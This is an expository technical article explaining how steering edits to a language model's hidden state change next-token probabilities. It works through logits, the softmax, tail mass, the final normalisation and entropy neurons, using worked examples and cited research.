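# Why small edits to a language model's hidden state can make rare tokens likely, and how to prevent it

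## From hidden state to next-token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed list called the vocabulary. At each step, the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Inside the network, the text is represented by hidden states, which are vectors of typically a few thousand numbers that each layer updates in turn. People can edit these vectors while the model runs to change its output without retraining it. Such an edit often makes the intended tokens more likely, but it can also multiply the probabilities of thousands of unrelated tokens, many of which rarely occur in the training data. How this happens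 depends on the last few steps of a prediction.

### Scoring one prediction

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) uses the example of the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the". Both "cup" and "glass" are likely continuations. After its last layer, the model has one vector for the last token of this sentence, the final hidden state $h$, which summarises the context for predicting the next token.

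The model first normalises $h$. In the variant called RMSNorm, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its $d$ coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma_j$:

$$x_j = \gamma_j \, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gemma 4, a current family of models whose weights anyone can download, uses RMSNorm, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates beforehand and adds a learned constant afterwards.

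Next comes the scoring. The model stores a token vector $w_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and these vectors form the rows of its unembedding matrix. The dot product of a token vector with the normalised state is that token's logit, $\ell_t = w_t \cdot x$. (Some models add a fixed number per token as well.) The softmax then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

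$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\ell_s}}$$

This example works through the whole calculation with invented numbers, two-coordinate vectors and a vocabulary of three tokens. Let $h = (7, 1)$. The mean square of its coordinates is $(49 + 1)/2 = 25$, so the model divides $h$ by $\sqrt{25} = 5$ to get $(1.4,\ 0.2)$. It then multiplies each coordinate by the matching learned weight in $(1, 5)$, which gives the normalised state $x = (1.4,\ 1.0)$.

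| Token | Token vector | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 2) | 4.8 | 121.5 | 73.1% |
| glass | (2, 1) | 3.8 | 44.7 | 26.9% |
| Thursday | (−2, 0.6) | −2.2 | 0.11 | 0.07% |

Real models do the same thing at a much larger scale. GPT-2 maps a state of 768 numbers to 50,257 logits (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). Xu, like Stolfo and colleagues, multiplies the learned weights $\gamma$ into the unembedding matrix before analysing it. This leaves the logits unchanged, but the token vectors they study are no longer the raw rows stored in the model.

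### Log-odds and the common shift

The sum in the softmax ties every token's probability to every logit, which makes single probabilities awkward to reason about. Ratios are easier, because the sum cancels:

$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \ell_a - \ell_b = (w_a - w_b)\cdot x$$

This quantity is the log-odds of token $a$ against token $b$. In the example, "cup" leads "glass" by 1.0, so it is $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$ times as likely. It leads "Thursday" by 7.0, so it is about 1,100 times as likely.

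Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. If all three logits rise by 10, each exponential grows by a factor of about 22,000, and so does their sum, so the probabilities stay at 73.1%, 26.9% and 0.07%. Raising only the logit for "glass" by 1.2 makes "glass" more likely than "cup". *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to edits: a vector that moves all logits by an equal amount doesn't change the prediction, however long the vector is. A large logit, or a large dot product between an edit and a token vector, is thus informative only when compared with the values for the other tokens.

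Differences between logits affect the odds exponentially. If one token's logit rises by 1 relative to all the others, its odds are multiplied by about 2.7. A rise of 5 multiplies them by about 148.

### Rare tokens and improbable tokens

An "unlikely token" can be rare, meaning that it seldom occurs in the training data, or improbable, meaning that it has a very low probability in the current context. "Thursday" is common in English but improbable after "She poured the milk into the". A fragment of an unusual surname may be rare, but once a text has used the name several times, the model can put nearly all the probability on that fragment when the name recurs.

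Modern language models have large vocabularies (Gemma 4's has about 262,000 tokens), and most of those tokens are rare. *FR-Spec* (2025), a paper on speeding up text generation, reports that the rarest three quarters of the vocabulary made up only 5% of occurrences in a one-billion-token sample of SlimPajama, a training corpus. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) repeats the count for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. There, the rarest 87.4% of the vocabulary, or about 112,000 of roughly 128,000 tokens, made up only 5% of occurrences. The share depends on the corpus, and a token that is rare in Wikipedia, such as a piece of source code, may not be rare in the model's training data.

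Rare tokens are improbable in nearly every context, partly because their average probability is low. If a model fits its training text well, the average probability it gives a token across all contexts is close to the token's frequency. A token that makes up one in ten million tokens of the text therefore has an average probability of about 0.00001%, so its probability can reach 1% in at most about one context in 100,000.

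In Pythia 410M, a small research model with public training data, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions were closer to the overall token frequencies. Rare tokens therefore tend to have the lowest probabilities when the context gives little guidance. The researchers also found individual neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of these neurons lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones as its activation grows. They report such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B as well, though all these models are small and old by now. The finding matters for edits because such a neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state, and that is enough to raise the logits of rare tokens as a class.

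The overlap runs mostly in one direction. In any given context almost the whole vocabulary is improbable, common words included.

### Tail mass

*A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 distributes probability across tokens in a single prediction. On snippets of *Hamlet*, about five tokens formed the head, usually with a probability of at least 1% each. They were followed by a long body, where probability fell as a power of rank, and a tail beyond rank 100,000. Power laws fitted to the most probable tenth of the vocabulary, in more than 100,000 predictions on Wikipedia articles, had exponents clustered around 1.8. With that exponent, a token at ten times the rank of another has about one sixtieth of its probability.

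The number of tokens grows as their probabilities shrink, so tokens that each look negligible can together have a much larger probability than any one of them. By a rough calculation from the exponent of 1.8, the tokens between rank 1,000 and rank 12,825, where the fits end, together hold about 1,100 times the probability of the token at rank 1,000.

The useful quantity is therefore the tail mass, the total probability of all tokens that were improbable before an edit. The cutoff for "improbable" is a matter of choice. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) sets it at rank 1,000 and reports an average tail mass of 0.031% for Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, over 2,000 samples from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. This figure is doubtful because the same table reports an average of 3,247 tokens with a probability above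 0.001% each. At least 2,247 of those must rank below 1,000, and together they have a probability of more than 2.2%. A tail mass of 3.1% would be consistent with this, so the fraction 0.031 may have been mislabeled as a percentage.

Even the smaller figure matters over a long text. Suppose the tail mass is 0.031% at every step and the sampling program draws from the full distribution. A passage of 500 tokens then has a 14% chance of containing at least one token from the tail. Now suppose an edit multiplies the tail mass by ten, to 0.31%. Each single prediction still looks almost untouched, but the chance for the passage rises to 79%. (These are calculations, not measurements.)

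One such token can also damage the text that follows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition. The sampled token goes back into the context, so the model has to continue a text unlike those it learned from, and its predictions become more scattered. In the paper's toy model, if the context contains even one token seen only once in training, all later tokens are sampled from a high-entropy distribution. Uncertainty per step then grows at a rate proportional to the probability of emitting a rare token. Real models can presumably recover from some odd tokens, so the toy model is best treated as a pessimistic case.

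A group of rare tokens whose logits rise together also needs a much smaller increase to become likely than a single rare token does. A token with a probability of one in a million needs its logit to rise by 13.8, relative to all others, to reach 50%. Ten thousand such tokens have a combined probability of 1%, and raising all their logits by 4.6 relative to the other tokens brings that to 50%.

### What an edit is

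An edit, or steering vector, is a vector $u$ that someone adds to a hidden state while the model runs, leaving its stored weights as they are. In the simplest case the addition happens just before scoring, after the final normalisation. Each logit then becomes

$$\ell_t' = w_t \cdot (x + u) = \ell_t + w_t \cdot u$$

so every token receives a bonus or a penalty equal to the dot product of its token vector with the edit. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, observe that a fixed edit of this kind amounts to a soft blacklist: it adds the same bias to a given token's logit in every context. The reverse does not hold. A blacklist can set each token's bias separately, whereas an edit has only as many adjustable numbers as the hidden state has coordinates. In Gemma 3's 4-billion-parameter model a few thousand numbers have to move 262,000 logits, and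 a vector chosen to raise five of them will in general shift nearly all the rest by some amount.

People accept this risk because edits take little computation and can be undone. Han and colleagues worked on reducing toxicity and controlling sentiment. In their toxicity test, a learned soft blacklist on a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 brought the average maximum toxicity of continuations down to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.365 for LoRA, a light form of retraining, on a model of the same size. Entesari and colleagues have a broader purpose, test-time alignment, which means adapting a model to a goal at the moment of use. The goal may differ between users, change over time, or exist only as a scoring program whose inner workings are hidden, and retraining for each case would be impractical. They use the term "oversteering" for the risk that an edit pushes the hidden state away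 from anything the model produces naturally and makes the text worse.

Many edits change the hidden state at an earlier layer instead. The remaining layers transform the edit before it reaches the token vectors, and the final normalisation rescales the result, so the formula above no longer gives the change in the logits.

The editor wants to move probability among a few tokens without affecting the rest. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, using a sentence that breaks off after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". The likely next tokens are "maintain" and "operate", and the edit should move their probability to "maintains" and "operates". Adding a vector eventually made the third-person forms the most likely, but as the edit grew, a significant share of the probability first went to other tokens, such as "to". Since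 "to" is one of the most common words in English, rarity can't be the whole explanation for unwanted tokens. This error is also easy to spot, because a single token with a large probability shows up in any list of the top ten. When the same amount of probability spreads over thousands of rare tokens, each may still have a negligible probability after the edit, and an editor who checks only the top candidates won't notice the problem until one of the rare tokens appears in the text.

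## Calculating which tokens an edit will raise

An editor can work out which tokens an edit favours before generating any text by multiplying the edit by the model's token vectors. This is the same arithmetic the model does to score a single prediction. The result is exact for an edit added after the final normalisation. For an edit added just before it, the result is exact only if the normalisation still divides by the number it used for the unedited state. Xu fixes that number so that the logits change linearly with the state, and reports that the main comparisons still hold when the model recomputes it. The calculations below also keep it fixed.

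### The multiplication rule

Since an edit $u$ adds $w_v \cdot u$ to the logit of token $v$ and the softmax exponentiates logits, the edit multiplies probabilities:

$$p'_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v + w_v \cdot u}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s + w_s \cdot u}} = \frac{p_v \, e^{w_v \cdot u}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s p_s \, e^{w_s \cdot u}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by the old softmax sum gives the second. The edit multiplies each old probability by $e^{w_v \cdot u}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

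$Z$ is the average of the tokens' factors, weighted by their old probabilities, so the likely tokens almost entirely determine it when the edit is modest. A token becomes more probable only if its factor exceeds $Z$, so a positive dot product with the edit is not enough. If the likely tokens all have a dot product of 3 with the edit, a token with a dot product of 2 falls to about 37% of its old probability.

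An edit can also make rare tokens more likely without raising their logits. Suppose an edit lowers the logit of a token with 90% probability by 5 and leaves every other logit alone. $Z$ is then about 0.106, so every other token becomes 9.4 times as likely, and a tail mass of 0.031% becomes 0.29%. Whether that counts as damage is debatable, since the tail's share of the probability on the other tokens hasn't changed, but someone who samples from the full distribution will see more rare tokens.

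Since a fixed edit gives a token the same bonus in every context, the editor can compute the dot products $w_v \cdot u$ once, sort the vocabulary by them and read the top few hundred entries. The new probabilities also depend on $p_v$ and $Z$, which vary with the context. A token near the top of the list may therefore be harmless in a context where its probability starts at one in a trillion, but a nuisance where it starts at one in a hundred thousand.

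### Log-odds and the shortest edit that makes a tie

$Z$ cancels from the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p'_a}{p'_b} = \log\frac{p_a}{p_b} + (w_a - w_b)\cdot u$$

If token $b$ leads token $a$ by a logit gap $g$, the two tie when $(w_a - w_b)\cdot u = g$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so any edit that produces a tie satisfies

$$\|u\| \ge \frac{g}{\|w_a - w_b\|}$$

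and the shortest such edit points along $w_a - w_b$. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, prove the same fact from the other side: among all edits of length $\epsilon$, the most that $a$ can gain on $b$ is $\epsilon\,\|w_a - w_b\|$ logits.

Suppose one token has a probability of one in a billion and the most likely token has a probability of 50%. Their logits differ by about 20. If the difference between their token vectors has length 2, an edit must have length at least 10 to make the two tokens equally likely.

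A token can tie with the current favourite without being the most likely, since a third token may have overtaken both. The log-odds between tokens can also change as intended while the probabilities of those tokens collapse. Park and colleagues make this point about edits designed to change the logit difference between "king" and "queen" without changing the one between "king" and "King". Such an edit can work as designed while all three words lose most of their probability because other logits rise.

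### Testing the dot-product explanation

A common explanation for stray rare tokens is that token vectors have high dot products with one another, so an edit meant to raise one token also raises others. Whether this is right depends on which dot products it refers to.

The simplest edit pushes the hidden state along the target token's own vector, $u = k\,w_a$. This raises the logit of token $v$ by $k\,(w_v \cdot w_a)$, so the explanation is correct for this edit: the tokens that gain are those with a high dot product with the target. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) derives the same dot product for a training update that uses the next token's own vector as its target. The paper's proof that other tokens stay nearly unchanged assumes that distinct token vectors are nearly at right angles, so it doesn't apply where they aren't.

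The target gains $k\,\|w_a\|^2$. Another token gains more if $w_v \cdot w_a$ exceeds $\|w_a\|^2$, which can only happen if its vector is longer than the target's. If all token vectors were equally long, the target would always gain most from a push along its own vector. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) hypothesises that their lengths are roughly equal, but that still leaves room for exceptions in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Khorasani and colleagues construct an extreme exception, a token whose vector is exactly twice the target's. Every push towards the target then raises that token twice as much, so the target falls further behind it.

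Khorasani and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences that break off before a verb and edited the final hidden state of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to switch the verb between singular and plural. They scored how completely the edit changed the grammatical number, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pushing only towards the wanted verb scored 0.74, while pushing towards the wanted verb and away from the original one scored 0.94. The two edits scored almost the same on leaving an unrelated property intact. Both measures come from classifiers that read the hidden state, so they don't show how the edits affected the rest of the vocabulary. The difference between 0.74 and 0.94 may also partly reflect the size of the edits rather than their direction, because the method takes steps proportional to the vectors it uses, and these differ in length.

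### A rare token that overtakes the target

This example uses three tokens with invented vectors. The currently most likely token $c$ has the vector $(0, 2)$, the target $a$ has $(2, 0)$ and a rare token $r$ has $(3, 1)$. Their initial probabilities are 90%, 9.99% and 0.01%, which corresponds to a normalised state of about $(-4.0, -2.9)$. The edit is $k$ times the target's vector, or $(2k, 0)$. It raises the logits of $c$, $a$ and $r$ by 0, $4k$ and $6k$.

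| $k$ | Length of edit | $c$ | $a$ (target) | $r$ (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2 | 14.1% | 85.3% | 0.63% |
| 1.63 | 3.3 | 1.3% | 96.2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.3% | 94.5% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 6 | under 0.01% | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| 3.45 | 6.9 | under 0.01% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | under 0.01% | 25.1% | 74.9% |

At $k = 1$, the edit has raised the probability of the target $a$ from 10% to 85%, while $r$ has grown 63-fold but is still below 1%. The probability of $a$ peaks at 96.2% near $k = 1.63$, after which pushing harder towards $a$ makes it less likely. The odds of $r$ against $a$ start at 1 to 999 and grow by a factor of $e^{2k}$, so the two tokens are equally likely when $2k = \ln 999$, or $k \approx 3.45$.

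The tie formula gives a shorter edit than moving along the target's own vector, which needs a length of 1.10 to reach a tie. The favourite's logit is 2.2 above the target's, and $w_a - w_c = (2, -2)$ has length 2.83, so an edit of length $2.2/2.83 = 0.78$ in that direction is enough. This direction also raises $a$ and $r$ equally, so $r$ stays at a thousandth of the target's probability however long the edit is. The formula does not guarantee this for other vectors.

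### What counts as a small edit

None of the edits in the table is small. The state has a length of about 4.9, so even at $k = 1$ the edit is 40% as long as the state, and at $k = 4$ it is much longer than the state. The example shows that a rare token can overtake the target, but not that a small edit is enough to cause this.

In a real model, an edit's length is a poor guide to how much it will raise a token's logit. RMSNorm scales a state of 4,096 coordinates to a length of 64, before applying its learned weights, so an edit 5% as long has a length of 3.2. If we assume that a token vector has length 1, we can calculate that this edit could raise the token's logit by up to 3.2, which would multiply the exponential of the logit by about 25. An edit of the same length in a random direction would typically change the logit by only about 0.05, because a random direction in so many dimensions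 is nearly at right angles to any given token vector. Entesari and colleagues also stress that edits of equal length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts.

It makes more sense to judge whether an edit is small by how much it changes the logits. For comparison, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that running a model at a different numerical precision changes the logits by about 0.026 per token (root mean square). The most likely token changes only if a competitor gains more on it than the gap between them, so changes of this size usually replace it only when another token is nearly tied with it. The gap between the second and third candidates is typically well above 0.1 logits, which is too large for these changes to reverse their order.

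A relative rise of 0.026 logits would increase a tail mass of 0.031% only to 0.032%. Multiplying the tail mass by ten takes a relative rise of about 2.3 logits, nearly 90 times as much. An edit can therefore be large enough to change the top token when the leading candidates are close, yet far too small to make rare tokens likely. Consistent with this, Xu finds edits that barely move the logits overall but reverse the order of two leading candidates. If rare tokens appear after an edit, the edit probably moved some logits by several units, whatever its length.

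### Dot products that don't matter, or that help

In the three-token example, the dot product that caused the trouble was the one between the rare token and the target. The dot product between the rare token and the current favourite has the opposite effect. The squared length of the difference between their vectors is

$$\|w_r - w_c\|^2 = \|w_r\|^2 + \|w_c\|^2 - 2\,w_r \cdot w_c$$

so with the two lengths given, a higher dot product makes the difference shorter. By the tie formula, a shorter difference means that $r$ needs a longer edit to catch up. Suppose both vectors have length 2 and the favourite leads by 10 logits. If the vectors are at right angles, an edit of length 3.5 can produce a tie. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, it takes at least 11.2. Similar vectors go up and down together, and the favourite keeps its lead.

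High dot products between token vectors can also come from a component that all the vectors share. Write each vector as $w_v = m + \tilde{w}_v$, where $m$ is the shared component. When the edit is applied, $m$ contributes the same amount, $m \cdot u$, to every logit, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. In the three-token example, adding $(10, 10)$ to all three vectors increases the dot product of $r$ and $a$ from 6 to 266, but the edit $(2, 0)$ changes the probabilities exactly as before. The higher dot product therefore doesn't help predict which tokens the edit will raise. For the same reason, Xu removes the shared component before analysing a model.

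If the editor builds the edit from a token vector, however, the edit also contains $m$. The relative logits then move by $\tilde{w}_v \cdot (\tilde{w}_a + m)$, and the term $\tilde{w}_v \cdot m$ differs from token to token. With $(10, 10)$ added to all the vectors, the target's vector becomes $(12, 10)$. An edit of length 2 in that direction raises the target's logit by only 0.5 relative to the favourite's, compared with 4 for the edit $(2, 0)$. It also raises the rare token's logit by 2.8 relative to the target's, instead of 2. Most of the edit's length comes from the shared component, and that component gives the largest increase to tokens whose vectors extend furthest in its direction.

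Subtracting one token vector from another removes $m$, the component they share, from the edit. For several tokens at once, Khorasani and colleagues add the vectors of the wanted tokens ("are", "were") and subtract those of the unwanted ones ("is", "was"). This also removes $m$ if both groups have the same number of tokens. An edit that adds twenty wanted token vectors and subtracts none contains $20m$.

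High dot products among the rare tokens matter because any edit raises two tokens with nearly the same vector by nearly the same amount. Their rises differ by at most $\|u\|$ times the distance between their vectors. Thousands of rare tokens whose vectors are close will therefore rise or fall together.

The explanation is therefore right about dot products with the target when the edit follows the target's own vector. For edits in general, whether a token $v$ rises depends on how far its dot product with the edit $u$ exceeds those of the currently likely tokens. If only one token $c$ is currently likely, this difference is $(w_v - w_c)\cdot u$. Dot products between token vectors affect it only indirectly, and some of them make a rare token harder to raise.

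### When a whole group rises

The multiplication rule works for groups as well. Let $T$ be the total probability of a group of tokens. Let $F$ be the average factor $e^{w_v\cdot u}$ within the group and $G$ the average factor among all other tokens, both weighted by the old probabilities. The group's new total $T'$ satisfies

$$\frac{T'}{1 - T'} = \frac{T}{1 - T}\cdot\frac{F}{G}$$

and $\ln(F/G)$ is the group's relative rise in logits.

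If 50,000 rare tokens each have a probability of one in a billion, their total probability is 0.005%. Raising their logits by 5 relative to all other tokens multiplies their odds by 148 and brings the total to 0.74%. If the edit has the same effect at every step, a 500-token passage then has a 97% chance of containing at least one of them. Raising their logits by 10 brings the total to 52%.

Even then, each token in the group has a probability of only about one in 100,000, so none would appear in a list of the top ten candidates. If the edit changes the logits of those ten equally, the list would show the same tokens in the same order, with the same ratios between their probabilities. The probabilities themselves would fall by about half, for example from 60% to 29%. The editor could easily overlook this drop if their software rescales the top ten to add up to 100% or shows only their ranks.

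The group reaches a combined probability of 50% at a relative rise of 9.9 logits, while one of its tokens alone needs a rise of 20.7 to reach 50%. The difference is the logarithm of the number of tokens in the group, $\ln 50{,}000 = 10.8$, and the same formula holds for any group of equally likely tokens that rise together.

When tokens' rises are independent, a few tokens receive much of the probability. Suppose the same 50,000 tokens get independent rises from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.16 logits, while the likely tokens' logits don't change. These rises multiply the tokens' probabilities by 148 on average, so their expected total is again about 0.7%. Half of that total comes from the roughly 40 tokens that rise by more than 10 logits. The largest rise is typically about 13 logits, which gives that token a probability of roughly 0.06%, nearly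 4,000 times the probability of each token under the shared rise.

If the changes in logits have a standard deviation of 4.5, the token that rises most typically gains almost 19 logits. That takes its probability from one in a billion to about 10%, enough to put it among the ten most probable tokens. A handful of others rise nearly as much, but banning tokens one by one makes some progress. It makes almost none when a large group of tokens rises together, because removing 40 tokens from a group of 50,000 equally probable ones lowers the group's total probability by less than 0.1%.

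Real edits probably raise some tokens together and others individually. The frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found show that tokens can rise together. How much of an edit's effect is shared depends on how the model's token vectors cluster, which the editor has to measure.

### The limit of a long edit

As an edit gets longer in a fixed direction, one token eventually takes all the probability. Write the edit as $u = s\,\hat{u}$, where $\hat{u}$ has length 1, and let $m^*$ be the token whose vector has the largest dot product with $\hat{u}$. Then for any other token $v$

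$$\frac{p'_v}{p'_{m^*}} = \frac{p_v}{p_{m^*}}\; e^{-s\,(w_{m^*} - w_v)\cdot\hat{u}}$$

which shrinks towards zero as $s$ grows. (If several tokens tie for the largest dot product, they share the probability in proportion to where they started.) Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a limit of this kind for a simplified model and treat real models separately.

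The starting probability has no influence on which token wins, only on how long the edit must be. Token $m^*$ overtakes token $a$ at

$$s = \frac{\ln(p_a / p_{m^*})}{(w_{m^*} - w_a)\cdot\hat{u}}$$

In the three-token example, $r$ gains one logit on $a$ for every unit of edit length and overtakes it at a length of 6.9. If $r$ had started at a probability of one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, it would have overtaken $a$ at 18.4. The edit would be less than three times as long, even though $r$ started 100,000 times less likely. If an edit favours an improbable token over the target, the token can therefore overtake the target at a much shorter length than its probability suggests.

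In some models, no edit can make certain tokens the most probable. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) considers the convex hull of the token vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If a token's vector lies inside the hull, then whatever direction the hidden state points in, some other token's vector has a larger dot product with it. If the model also adds no fixed number to each token's score, a token inside the hull can't be the most probable one in any state, with or without an edit. The paper notes that infrequent words often have shorter vectors and may end up inside the hull, which would mean that rare tokens in those models were the least able to become the most probable.

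That finding describes larger models poorly. Demeter and colleagues trained small models on the WikiText-2 corpus, with 50 to 200 coordinates per token vector. For each interior word, they found the highest probability the model gave it anywhere in the training text. The top 500 of these peaks averaged 0.004% in the smallest model and 40% in the better of the two 200-coordinate models. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) used an exact method to check 150 public models for tokens that can never come first. They found such tokens in 13 of the 143 translation models and in none of the seven language models.

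The search for a hidden state in which a given token scores highest starts from that token's own vector. If another token scores higher there, the search moves along the difference between the two token vectors, by twice the distance that the tie formula gives, and tries again. It easily found such a state for most tokens. Some edit can make nearly every token the most likely one, including nearly every rare token. Even a token that can never be the most likely can belong to a group of tokens that together hold half the probability.

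### Multiplying the token vectors instead

Some methods appear to leave the hidden state alone and change the token vectors. The main example is LM-Steer, the method that Han and colleagues propose. It replaces every token vector $w_v$ with $(I + \epsilon M)\,w_v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $M$ is a learned matrix and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. The new logit is

$$x \cdot (I + \epsilon M)\,w_v = (x + \epsilon M^\top x)\cdot w_v$$

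where $M^\top$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is an ordinary logit, computed with the old token vectors and an edited state. Multiplying all the token vectors by a matrix therefore amounts to adding the edit $u = \epsilon M^\top x$, and the multiplication rule applies without change. Han and colleagues in fact run LM-Steer by changing the state. It is faster, and it avoids a complication in the many models that use the same stored vectors to read tokens in and to score them.

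The edit now depends on $x$, so it differs from one context to the next, whereas a fixed edit shifts the log-odds between two tokens by the same amount in every context. Han and colleagues illustrate this limit with a model that always writes "AB". No fixed edit can make it write "AB" and "BA" equally often, because a bonus large enough to make half the texts start with B would also apply to the second letter, where a text that began with B needs an A. A matrix can favour B in the first position and A in the second.

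Because this edit varies with the context, a single sorted list of dot products no longer describes it. The editor has to compute $\epsilon M^\top x$ for a sample of contexts and check the ranking in each. For a given state, raising $\epsilon$ still lengthens the edit in a fixed direction, so the long-edit limit holds here too. In a test on reducing toxicity, Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to eight times its starting value. The share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 56% to 12%, while perplexity (a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, where lower values suggest more fluent writing) rose from 24.2 to 31.3.

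That moderate loss of fluency may understate the effect on rare tokens. In their toxicity experiments, Han and colleagues sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. With such a cutoff, a group of rare tokens could rise from almost zero to several percent of the total probability without any of them appearing in the text.

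## Edits made before the final normalisation or in earlier layers

The multiplication rule needs adjusting when an edit passes through the final normalisation, or through whole layers, before it reaches the token vectors. Starting with the normalisation is easier because every such edit passes through it.

### What the final normalisation does to an edit

Suppose the editor adds a vector $\delta$ to the final hidden state $h$ just before RMSNorm. The model now divides by a different number, because the length of the state has changed. Let $u$ be the edit as it would look after normalisation with the old divisor. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$, the new logit of token $v$ is

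$$\ell'_v = c\,(\ell_v + w_v \cdot u), \qquad c = \frac{\|h\|}{\|h + \delta\|}$$

The expression in brackets is the calculation from the previous section. The only new quantity is $c$, which multiplies every logit and therefore every gap between logits. An edit that lengthens the state makes $c$ less than 1 and narrows all the gaps, while one that shortens the state widens them.

An edit that points exactly along the state has no effect. For example, doubling $h$ doubles every logit inside the bracket, but $c = 1/2$ then halves them again. An edit perpendicular to the state and $r$ times its length gives $c = 1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$.

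Normalisation also changes the effect of very long edits. The length of the normalised state doesn't grow with the edit, so the logits approach finite values and no single token takes all the probability. In the earlier three-token example, if the learned weights are equal, the normalised state keeps its length of 4.9. As the edit towards the target gets longer, the rare token's probability then approaches 99.3% and the target's approaches 0.7%.

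Ignoring the change in the divisor can cause large errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the outputs of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, from GPT-2 Small's final state, one head at a time. They predicted the change in the correct token's logit with the divisor held fixed, with an error of 49% of the average true change. They compared raw logits, so part of this error may be a shift common to all tokens, which wouldn't affect the probabilities.

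### Flattening in numbers

An edit that has the same dot product with every token vector can still flatten the prediction, although by the multiplication rule it should have no effect. If the edit lengthens the state, the normalisation shrinks everything else in the state, which makes the prediction flatter. *INTRYGUE* (2026) compares this to raising the softmax temperature, the number by which all logits are divided before the softmax. Here the temperature is $1/c$.

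Suppose one token leads 100,000 others by 20 logits each. The table shows the calculated effect of perpendicular edits of different lengths.

| Length of edit, relative to the state | $c$ | Gap in logits | Total probability of the 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 19.98 | 0.02% |
| 0.48 | 0.9 | 18 | 0.15% |
| 1.73 | 0.5 | 10 | 82% |

Narrowing the gaps by a tenth multiplies the tail mass by about seven, and halving them gives the tail most of the probability. Even then the leading token has 18%, far more than any other single token.

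Flattening raises the least probable tokens most, relative to the top token. If every gap shrinks by a tenth, a token 20 logits below the top token moves 2 logits closer to it, while a token 2 logits below moves 0.2 closer.

The table also shows that flattening needs a long edit. An edit 5% as long as the state raises the tail mass by only 2.5% of its old value, and multiplying the tail mass by ten would take an edit about half as long as the state. Flattening at the final state therefore can't explain why rare tokens become likely after an edit that is short compared with that state.

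For long edits, the main effect can come from the final normalisation rescaling the state. If the state has 4,096 coordinates, the normalisation's learned weights are 1 and the token vectors have length 1, an edit 0.48 times as long as the state in a random direction would typically move a token's logit by about 0.4 through its dot product with the token's vector. The rescaling caused by the same edit would narrow a gap of 20 logits by 2.

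### Neurons that flatten predictions

Stolfo and colleagues found evidence that models use this mechanism themselves. They studied neurons in the last layer. Each one acts like an edit along a fixed output vector, and the neuron's current activation sets the size of the edit.

According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues had named some of these "entropy neurons" in 2024 because they changed the entropy of predictions (how widely a prediction spreads its probability) but hardly changed the ranking of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues searched for such neurons by looking for a long output vector that adds nearly the same amount to every token's score. They computed the variance of the cosines between the output vector and every token vector. Six neurons in GPT-2 Small stood out with long vectors and very low variance.

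The researchers then replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They repeated this with the normalisation's divisor held fixed, which made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons but removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons. The divisor accounted for about 80% of that effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

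The output vectors of GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons lay almost entirely in about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 dimensions. These dimensions hardly affect the logits, and Stolfo and colleagues call them an effective null space. They suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, encourages it. A Pythia 160M model trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise identical model trained without it.

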